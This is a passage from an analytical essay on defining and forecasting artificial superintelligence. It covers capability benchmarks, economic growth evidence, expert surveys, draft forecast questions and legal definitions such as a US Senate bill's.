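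Genewein and colleagues mention a definition under which an AI is an ASI if it does virtually as well alone as with a large group of people. They chose a lower bar for their own work, but the comparison is a good test of whether to credit the model alone or the team of model and people. If people still improve the results a lot, the judge should credit the team.

### Six cases

The table applies the procedure to six cases as of December 2026. To meet the ability condition, a system must clearly beat the best experts in nine fields out of ten and match a median professional in the tenth. Because the definition says "capable of", the three columns on change show what would happen if people used the system wherever that was profitable under ordinary law.

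| Case | General AI | Greatly outstrips humans | Revolutionary technology and economy | Very wide range of sectors | Much shorter timescales | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman protein-structure predictor | Unmet | Partly met, at one task | Partly met, in biology | Unmet | Partly met, for finding structures | Does not qualify |
| Electricity | Unmet | Unmet | Met | Met | Unmet, about 70 years | Does not qualify |
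| Research organization with 50,000 staff | Unmet, not artificial | Partly met, beats individuals | Partly met | Unmet | Unmet | Does not qualify |
| Human brain emulation at a tenth of human speed | Met | Unmet | Unmet | Unmet | Unmet | Does not qualify |
| Leading public AI systems | Met | Partly met | Undecided, probably unmet | Undecided, probably unmet | Partly met, in mathematics | Does not qualify |
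| Stronger system its developer has not released | Met | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

The protein predictor is modeled on Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. This used to take months or years of laboratory work. Genewein and colleagues rule AlphaFold out as an ASI because it is superhuman in only one domain, and no later benefit to medicine could change that. AlphaFold can therefore also be used to check a set of tests, because if it passes them, they don't measure generality.

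Electricity transformed nearly every sector, but it doesn't meet the definition because it has no cognitive ability. It would fail even without the ability condition, because electrification took about as long as other large changes of its time.

The research organization is a closer case. It can develop and license a vaccine, which no individual could do alone, so it exceeds any standard based on what a single person can do. It fails mainly because it consists of humans. If it replaced its staff with AI one at a time, it would at some point become an artificial system, but the definition has no criterion for when. The organization also fails the speed condition almost by definition, since organizations like it set the pace of contemporary civilization.

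A brain emulation is a computer simulation detailed enough to reproduce a particular person's thinking. At a tenth of human speed, one copy takes ten years to do a year's work. A million copies would do 100,000 years of work each calendar year, twice as much as the research organization. But a chain of reasoning that takes the original person a year would take ten, however many copies ran. The copies might therefore add a great deal to research overall and still be too slow to help in an emergency.

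### What the public systems can do

The two highest-ranked public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Both easily count as general in the sense that excludes AlphaFold, because each can write proofs, software and legal documents. Whether they greatly outstrip humans depends on the kind of task.

METR's time horizons are probably the best-known measure. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. It then estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about one hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months. On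 METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

A 27-hour horizon is weak evidence of superhuman ability, because the model fails half of the tasks of that length, and a person finished them in order to set the time. A long horizon shows that AI is catching up with skilled people on longer and longer tasks. To show that AI greatly surpasses them, METR would need tasks that skilled people can't do, or a scoring system that gives more credit for much better work.

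The exact numbers are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) raises a more serious objection. It compares METR-based estimates of the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time with data from OpenAI and Google on work inside those companies. The METR-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

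Part of the gap probably arises because METR's tasks are well specified and often have answers a computer can check, while a colleague's request may leave out important details. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

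The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to test agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Progress has been extremely fast, but Fable 5.2 still did worse than the professional on 59% of the projects. Because the score also counts projects on which the AI only equals the professional, even a perfect score would not establish superhuman ability.

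In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, the research organization where she works. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI found in its own research that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model).

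The results in mathematics look very different. FrontierMath is Epoch's set of original, very hard problems whose answers a computer can check. The writer Benjamin Todd, who was more optimistic about AI progress than most forecasters, had predicted a top score of 32% by the end of 2026. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), he reports that models reached 94% by September. The Riemann proof came two months later and settled a conjecture from 1859 about how regularly the prime numbers are spread, which many mathematicians considered the most important open problem in their field. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which develop software and libraries for computer-checked mathematics, endorsed the proof the day after Alpöge announced it.

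Models do much worse when nobody can check the answer. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts on 60% of pairs, against an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that the model had any judgment. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

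This pattern probably arises because some abilities are easier to train than others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both fields, and answers in them can be checked automatically. That makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on tasks and receives rewards for correct answers. It is much harder to reward a model for choosing a good research direction, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

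The leading systems therefore partly meet the ability condition. They far exceed almost everyone in mathematics and do many programming tasks at least as well as skilled people. If the standard were the median adult, they would probably meet it in most fields that involve only reading and writing. But they don't beat the best experts in nine fields out of ten, and on some work they don't match an ordinary professional, so they don't meet the combined definition, whatever the economic evidence shows.

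### What has changed in the economy

The economic evidence still matters to anyone using the change and speed conditions separately, and so far it shows very little change. According to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), a quarter of US businesses use AI, as do over 60% of computing and publishing firms. In McKinsey's survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), only 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect, however small, on their operating profit, the same share as before.

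US productivity has been growing by 2.2% a year in Syverson's figures, and total working hours usually grow by 1% a year or less. Output is therefore growing by roughly 3% a year, a tenth of the usual threshold for explosive growth. If businesses using AI produced a quarter of all output and the rest kept growing at 3%, the AI users would have to raise their output by 111% in one year for the whole economy to grow by 30%, and nothing like this has happened.

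But the definition depends on what the systems are capable of, and people have barely begun to use the newest ones. McKinsey published its survey three months before Anthropic released Fable 5.2. A rough calculation can help estimate the potential effect on output. Remote cognitive work makes up about a third of the economy in Jones and Tonetti's example. If AI could do 41% of that work, as it did on the Remote Labor Index, it could take over about 14% of the economy. Even if AI became infinitely productive at those tasks, their formula gives a one-time rise in output of about 7%, or 24% if everyone who lost work found other jobs. Either rise would fall well short of the draft definition above, which requires output to more than double in three years.

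The calculation is crude because freelance projects may not represent other remote work, and because it leaves out any new technology that AI might invent. If AI made research several times more productive in most fields, growth could rise far more. The table therefore marks the economic elements "undecided, probably unmet". Faster progress in fields such as materials, energy and medicine would be a reason to change that mark, but these fields have had no broad acceleration comparable to the one in mathematics.

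Falling costs could also make a system meet the definition without any improvement in the AI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Many uses that lose money now would become profitable, so the same system could fail the change condition in 2026 and meet it in 2032.

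### Whether famous proofs count as a revolution

Mathematics is the one field where AI has clearly caused rapid change. In the 25 years to the end of 2025, people solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. AI helped to solve at least one more in 2026. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) covered an AI proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, whose implications one mathematician called "staggering". The full proof followed a month later. When the mathematician Jack Thorne gave a talk about it in Cambridge, the audience barely fit in the lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

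Genewein and colleagues list other recent results. AI has proved that solutions to certain equations describing fluid motion can break down in finite time, and it has proved a conjecture about when quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones. These results surely qualify as "revolutionary" if the word means that experts in a field have to rethink what is possible and how they should spend their careers.

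Proving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't mean that the systems have produced "revolutionary technological and economic advances". The proof is an advance in one field, mathematics, and is not itself a technology. Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, and the proof gives part of number theory a firmer basis without changing, for example, the software that tests whether numbers are prime. One fast test is guaranteed to work only if a generalized form of the hypothesis is true, but programmers have long used other tests that don't depend on it and have a negligible chance of error.

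Proofs often matter more for their methods than for their conclusions, because other people can apply the methods elsewhere. That benefit may come slowly here, because Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code for a computer to check. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that an attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". The October proof may be more useful for now, because experts have already worked through it. Other AIs might be able to use the longer proof without anyone understanding it.

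The Riemann proof, which Romero thinks changes everything, is strong evidence of ability but weaker evidence about the rest of the economy, because mathematics lacks almost every bottleneck that slows other fields. A proof needs no factory, patients, customers or planning permission, and a computer can check it overnight. If AI were going to transform one field years before the others, it would probably be mathematics. A judge should count a famous proof towards the ability condition immediately, but towards the change condition only when people outside mathematics start doing something differently because of it.

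Genewein and colleagues also list some achievements that are closer to technology. AI has improved circuits in commercially produced chips, translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, the operating system most servers use. Most sectors depend on computing, so these advances are better candidates than any theorem for the start of a broad change.

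### A system that nobody outside has seen

The leading developers have stronger models than the ones they sell. An outside judge can say that such a model is general, because it presumably does everything the public version does, but can say very little else about it.

The most detailed outside assessment so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had unusual access to the company and was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR was able to say which conclusions depended on redacted material, and it added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication would not have settled everything.

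Newsroom America summarizes the finding as a possible doubling in the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. That is an acceleration factor of 2 in one activity at one company, well short of ten across the economy. It could still be the start of an intelligence explosion, which would begin in AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubling rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, because the extra labor sped up research without running into a shortage of computing power. He now expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did before. But he calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable", since computing power could become the bottleneck later.

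OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, says that the company now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. If so, the company gets four times as much work done as its human researchers do alone, but OpenAI expects overall progress to rise by less than such figures suggest because research has many other bottlenecks.

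None of this is enough to decide whether a particular unreleased system greatly outperforms humans. A judge should therefore mark this condition "undecided", and should not change it to "unmet" just because the developer has published nothing.

### How judgments go wrong

A test stops being useful once the best systems get nearly everything right. A model that scores 94% on FrontierMath can gain only six more points, so a slightly better model and a vastly better one might get almost the same score. METR had this problem with its earlier tasks.

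Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, a more than twelvefold range.

Harder tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that, for 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours, having two specialists try each one would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars, not counting the work of designing the tasks. This expense tempts testers to guess how long tasks take people instead of measuring it. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a set of 228 tasks, people had done only 5 of the 31 longest, and METR estimated the times for the rest.

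Scores can also mislead about how large an improvement is. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat. For example, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found in METR's data that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A judge therefore can't decide from a graph alone whether an AI "greatly" exceeds people.

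People also raise the bar after each success. Before 2026, many would probably have accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a sign of superintelligence, and now it is tempting to ask for something else. Sometimes this is reasonable. If a system can help prove the hypothesis but does no better than chance at comparing research proposals, then a famous proof was a worse proxy for general ability than people thought. But the judge should explain the change, keep the old result on record and apply the new bar to people as well, because a bar is too high if it implies that the best human experts lack general intelligence.

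Developers decide which results the public sees, so if a company announces that its AI has solved three famous problems, outsiders can't tell how many it tried. Wording can mislead too. OpenAI's September description of an intern that can handle tasks lasting days is compatible with its November finding that agents complete under half of much shorter tasks, but the two give very different impressions. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing both. Judges should ask for the number of attempts as well as successes, and prefer tests that outsiders chose before seeing the model.

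The words "capable of" cause the most lasting difficulty. An AI that brings about a revolution is clearly capable of one, but if no revolution comes, its supporters can always blame slow companies, scarce computers or regulators, so no amount of ordinary growth would prove them wrong. Trials could provide some evidence earlier. A government might give ten materials laboratories full use of a system, leave ten similar ones without it, and compare what they produced after a year. If the first group progressed at 1.2 times the usual rate, a claim that the system could speed up technology tenfold would look very doubtful. But a good result would apply only to materials research, and the trial would take a year, while new models arrive every few months.

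## Turning the definition into a forecast question

A judge who lacks evidence can mark a system "undecided" until a trial finishes, but a forecaster needs an answer by a fixed date so that people can tell whether the forecast was any good. Croxton reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (November 2026) that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Nothing that happens in 2027 could prove those experts wrong, because they said only that it may arrive by then.

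### A date, a source and a rule for unclear cases

A forecast question needs a deadline, because a definition can apply at any time. The question also needs a source to settle it, such as a statistical agency or a named panel, and a rule for cases the source leaves unclear.

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has run questions about advanced AI for years, including one on when the first "weakly general" AI will appear. To qualify, a system has to pass several tests, including a conversation test like the one for the Loebner Silver Prize, an award from a chatbot contest that has since ended. The contest's organizers therefore can't judge whether a system passes. A separate Metaculus question about general AI can settle in three ways. Someone can demonstrate a system that passes every test, its developer can credibly state that it would pass, or the question's author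 and two AI experts can vote. Relying on the developer's statement is quick, but it leaves the decision to a company that may profit from the announcement.

Alexander (2026) complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that forecasting sites are constantly "gaming resolution criteria", the rules that decide how a question settles. Unclear rules also distort forecasts, because a user who expects a dispute over the rules will give a later date than one who thinks only about the AI.

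### Three versions of one definition

The combined definition covers what an AI is "capable of". A forecast question has to replace this with things that actually happen, because nobody publishes statistics on what could have happened. The ability condition then becomes a test that someone runs:

> By December 31, 2035, will one AI system have clearly beaten the best available experts in nine of ten listed fields, and at least matched a median professional in the tenth?

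The fields could be mathematics, software, medicine, law, chemistry, engineering, economics, teaching, writing and business planning. A panel chosen in advance by several national academies of science would set 20 tasks in each field. Judges would compare the AI's work with an expert's without knowing which was which. The AI would "clearly beat" the experts in a field if the judges preferred its work on at least 15 of the 20 tasks. An AI only as good as the experts would reach that score by luck about 2% of the time. The AI being tested could use any tools and computers its developer controls. A system whose developer refused the test would not count, and if the panel never ran any tests, the question would be void.

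The version for change alone doesn't mention AI:

> By December 31, 2040, will world output in some calendar year be at least 30% higher than in any earlier year, with most main sectors growing at least three times as fast as in 2000–2019?

Inflation-adjusted World Bank figures would settle the part about output, and the United Nations' national accounts would settle the part about sectors. Both organizations revise their figures, so the question should use those available two years after the end of the year being measured. The question leaves out technological advances, which no agency counts, and requires only one year of very rapid growth instead of the three in the draft definition above.

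The third version requires both:

> Will an AI pass the ability test by December 31, 2035, and will world output then meet the growth threshold in a calendar year that ends within five years of the test?

This version uses the order of events and the short interval between them as a proxy for causation. It therefore doesn't require proof that the AI caused the growth, which economists might dispute for a decade.

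| Event | Ability only | Change only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI passes the test in 2031, and world growth never exceeds 5% | Yes | No | No |
| Specialized AIs and robots raise growth to 35% in 2037, but no single system passes | No | Yes | No |
| An AI passes in 2032, and output grows 31% in 2036 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An AI passes in 2032, and output grows 31% in 2039 | Yes | Yes | No, two years too late |
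| A developer keeps a vastly superhuman system secret until 2041, and growth stays normal | No | No | No |
| World output falls by a quarter and recovers the next year | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| An AI proves another famous conjecture | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The table assumes that the panel runs its tests and that growth, where it is rapid, is broad enough to meet the sector rule.

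The probability that both conditions are met can't be higher than the probability of either one alone. Someone who gives 60% to the ability version and 15% to the combined version is implicitly giving a 25% chance (15/60) of rapid growth within five years if a superhuman AI arrives in time. Writing the questions separately lets others see and dispute this number. The number is also hard to estimate. Alexander reports that specialized AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but he lists conditional forecasts, about what will happen if something else does, among the remaining challenges.

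### Tasks by 2047, occupations by 2116

The largest body of forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In the fall of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked in two ways when AI would outperform humans at everything.

Some respondents gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others gave dates for the "full automation of labor", when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both groups were told to "Think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore jobs such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself. Both definitions therefore describe abilities and costs, without requiring any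 economic change.

The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116, a difference of 69 years. These dates are hard to reconcile, because an occupation consists largely of tasks. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap but suggest several possibilities. Respondents may have thought of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks. Also, only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

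The order of the questions could matter too. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, which now looks like a bad guess. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for automating everything.

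Finally, some respondents may have ignored the instruction and estimated when companies would adopt the machines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, also wrongly describes the estimate for occupations as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. This description could lead a reader to take the 69 years as the expected delay between superhuman AI and its effects on the economy, which the survey did not measure.

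The gap also appears in an earlier survey and in raw answers, so neither a single year nor the statistical method explains it. In the 2016 round, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers gave full automation of labor a 50% chance within 122 years, also far later than their date for tasks. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined the raw answers from 2023. Among people asked for the number of years until a 50% chance, the median was 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations.

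The statistical method affected how late the second date was. Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. Many respondents were almost certain that full automation of occupations would have happened by 2100, and many others were almost certain that it would not, so the average stays near the middle for centuries. In Adamczewski's table, the averaged forecast for occupations doesn't reach 80% until 2843. When he combined both wordings and took medians instead, he got a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

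Even when the wording was the same, the question format made a large difference to the forecasts. Half the respondents gave the year for a given probability, and half gave the probability for a given year. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second.

Neither 2047 nor 2116 can therefore serve as "the experts' date" for a combined definition. The surveyed researchers disagreed enormously, and their answers show that whoever writes the question can move the date by decades without changing what the AI must be able to do.

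### "Most", "90%" and "every"

Older surveys used less demanding definitions. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median estimate was a 50% chance by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) uses specific percentages instead of "most". The survey asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of the tasks humans are paid to do could be automated by AI. The median respondent thought AI could already automate 21.5%, and expected 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Respondents gave a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% by 2043 and 99% by 2068, so raising the threshold by nine percentage points added 25 years. "Every task" is stricter still, and a question that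 uses it will mostly measure opinions about the last few tasks. This is a good reason for the ability question to allow one mediocre field in ten.

A later AI Impacts survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes the expected arrival of advanced AI as "sooner than we thought". Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the answers date from December 2024 and that the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, less than two years after the survey, so even the newest large survey of researchers is now a poor guide to when AI will meet the ability condition.

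### Whether progress would speed up tenfold

The same series also asks whether AI's abilities would lead to rapid change. Respondents in 2023 read an argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer, as in 2016 and 2022, was that the argument was about as likely as not to be broadly correct (the "41–60%" option).

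Two other questions gave more precise numbers about what would follow high-level machine intelligence.

| Median probability in the 2023 survey | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Global technological progress speeds up dramatically | 20% | 80% |
| AI becomes vastly better than humans | 10% | 60% |

Respondents thought rapid change was more likely than vastly superhuman AI over both periods. Someone who held both two-year views could put the chance of both happening at no more than 10%. Many researchers apparently expected that large numbers of machines somewhat better than people would be enough to transform technology. A forecast question that required both conditions would exclude the outcome they thought most likely.

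Only about 300 people answered each question, and the questions were about technological progress, which no agency measures. It would be very hard to tell whether progress had become eight or twelve times faster after 2030.

### What forecasters now count as the last stages

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, divides the path to superintelligence into milestones based on ability. The earliest is the Automated Coder, which the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The later milestones are an AI that can do the job of the best human AI researcher, an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence.

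For the last of these, the AI must exceed the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and a median professional. In chess, a typical grandmaster is rated around 2,500 and the best player about 2,850, so the bar would be roughly 3,550, about the level of the best chess programs. Where such a scale exists, this version of "greatly" is much more usable than Chalmers's comparison with a mouse, but most work has no such rating.

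In the first quarter of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. A later update moved the group's dates slightly earlier again. A forecast question about this milestone would be hard to settle because no company has to choose between its engineers and its AI. The question would need a proxy, such as the number of engineers the company still employs.

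In 2025, the group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, though Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further. In July they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%, and Todd cites a range of 70–90%.

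Metaculus has separate questions about ability and change. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) defines a superintelligent AI as one that can do any task humans could do in 2021 at least as well as the best human in that field. This definition omits "greatly", since the AI only has to equal the best human. In late October 2025, the median forecast was about 33 months after the first weakly general AI, and Barnett (2020), another question page on the site, shows a range of 9 to 135 months. The median date for weakly general AI was October 2027, but by early 2026 it had moved later, to April 2028, according to a copy saved by Longterm Wiki. Adding 33 months to the April 2028 date, a rough method, gives a superintelligent AI around the start of 2031.

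The forecast dates for economic change are later. The median date for transformative AI was May 2040 as of February 2026, according to another copy on Longterm Wiki. Forecasters also expected that about four years after AGI, world output would be 25% higher than in any previous year, which is close to the growth threshold in the drafted question. The questions had different forecasters and definitions of AGI, so the intervals between their dates are only approximate.

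The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, uses scenarios instead of milestones. It has described a "slow" world in which AI is a useful assistant, a "moderate" one in which AI can run semi-autonomous laboratories, and a "rapid" one. In one description of the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any software engineer, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer.

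On the institute's standing panel of experts, the average answers for 2030 were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. A critic argued that the institute had misreported these figures as probabilities, because the panelists had predicted what share of the panel would later choose each scenario. A vote is a practical way to settle a vague question, but the difference matters to anyone copying the method, because a forecaster who is 90% sure of moderate progress might still expect a quarter of the voters to call it rapid.

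A separate study involving the institute's researchers forecast the US economy. Wladawsky-Berger writes that it surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists gave the moderate scenario a 47% chance and the rapid one 14%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

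| Annual US growth, median forecast | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists, if AI progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts, if AI progress is rapid | 3.7% | 5.3% |

These figures come from Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. When no scenario was assumed, the median growth forecast in every group was 2.5%. So the economists expected AI that surpasses people at most tasks to add about one percentage point to growth. Over 20 years, that would make the economy about 21% larger than otherwise. Growth of 3.5% is less than an eighth of the 30% that the change question requires. If the economists are right, the ability question could settle as "yes" and the other two as "no".

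The Metaculus forecasters and the economists can't both be right about growth, unless the rapid scenario falls well short of AGI. The scenario may be somewhat weaker than it sounds. Morningstar describes it as AI that surpasses humans on "most" cognitive and physical tasks, while the abstract of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* has "many". Neither description requires AI that "greatly outstrips" humans, so some economists might give higher growth figures for an AI that met the full ability condition. But the scenario does include physical tasks, which removes one of the most common reasons for expecting a bottleneck.

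### Which forecasts were wrong

Todd's review of 18 months of predictions gives some evidence about whose forecasts to trust. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast | 53% by the end of 2025 |
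| Length of software tasks on which AI succeeds 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
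| Revenue of all the leading AI companies | Todd: $225 billion by the end of 2026 | Possibly lower, but within his range |
| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect |

Nearly all forecasts of ability were too low. Todd says his own were wrong because progress had sped up in 2024 and he had assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He says he also misread benchmark scores, where going from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

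AI revenue has mostly exceeded forecasts, even those in *AI 2027*, which predicted faster gains in ability than have occurred. But forecasts about the wider economy have been right so far. What customers pay for AI is still a tiny share of world output, so the AI industry can grow far faster than expected without noticeably changing GDP.

The correct forecast on GDP is weaker evidence than the failed forecasts on ability. Predicting no large effect within 18 months is safe for almost any technology, and someone who expects explosive growth in 2035 would have made the same prediction. The economists' figures for 2050 remain untested. A forecaster using the three drafted questions should therefore move the ability date earlier in response to Todd's results, but has much less reason to move the date for change. The forecaster should revise the probability of both only after reconsidering how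 likely one is to follow the other.

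## Writing the definition into laws, treaties and company rules

A badly worded definition makes a forecast misleading, but in a law it can send someone to prison for building a harmless program, or leave a dangerous one legal. Legislators, treaty drafters and AI companies have all written rules about superintelligence or the steps towards it, and they have mostly dropped the requirement that the AI be able to transform the economy.

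### What a law needs from a definition

On Schuett's six criteria for a legal definition, the combined definition does well on flexibility, because it mentions no particular technology, and fairly well on clarity to non-experts. It does badly on precision and practicability, because an official would have to forecast economic growth to apply it. It is also too narrow for a safety rule, because it leaves out superhuman AI if bottlenecks prevent that AI from changing the economy.

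It is hard to write a definition that is both precise and lasting. The word "greatly" will still make sense in 2050, but it is too vague to settle disputes. Lawmakers usually compromise by putting a number in the law, which can settle disputes but goes out of date, and giving someone the power to change it.

A company also needs to know whether a model will be legal before it spends billions of dollars training it. If the law bans possession, a company that finds out only after training already possesses an illegal model. American courts can also strike down a criminal law so vague that ordinary people can't tell what it forbids.

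Two of Maas's historical cases show how rules go wrong. In the 1990s, the United States limited exports of fast computers, partly to keep them out of foreign weapons programs. The rules set these limits in theoretical operations per second, and the chips in ordinary computers soon reached them. By 1999, Apple was advertising a desktop Macintosh as a supercomputer that the export rules covered. Officials kept raising the limits, but determined buyers could get around them by linking many slower machines.

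The phrase "in orbit" in the Outer Space Treaty has not become outdated, but it left the Soviet Union a way around the ban. A law against releasing a superintelligence would have a similar loophole. A developer could comply by using the system only inside its own data center, which might be the most dangerous thing to do with it.

### A definition with little legal work to do

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) that September. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or can easily be modified to have, all of three characteristics:

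- It can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It can potentially modify its own functions in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight".

This bill sets a low bar for ability. An AI that only matched people at most tasks would usually be called an AGI, but the bill would call it a superintelligence if it also had the other two characteristics. In place of conditions on change and speed, the bill has a condition on danger to human control. The AI must "potentially exhibit the capacity" to do something that "could plausibly" get around oversight. Those qualifiers would make it hard to prove that any capable programming system lacked this characteristic.

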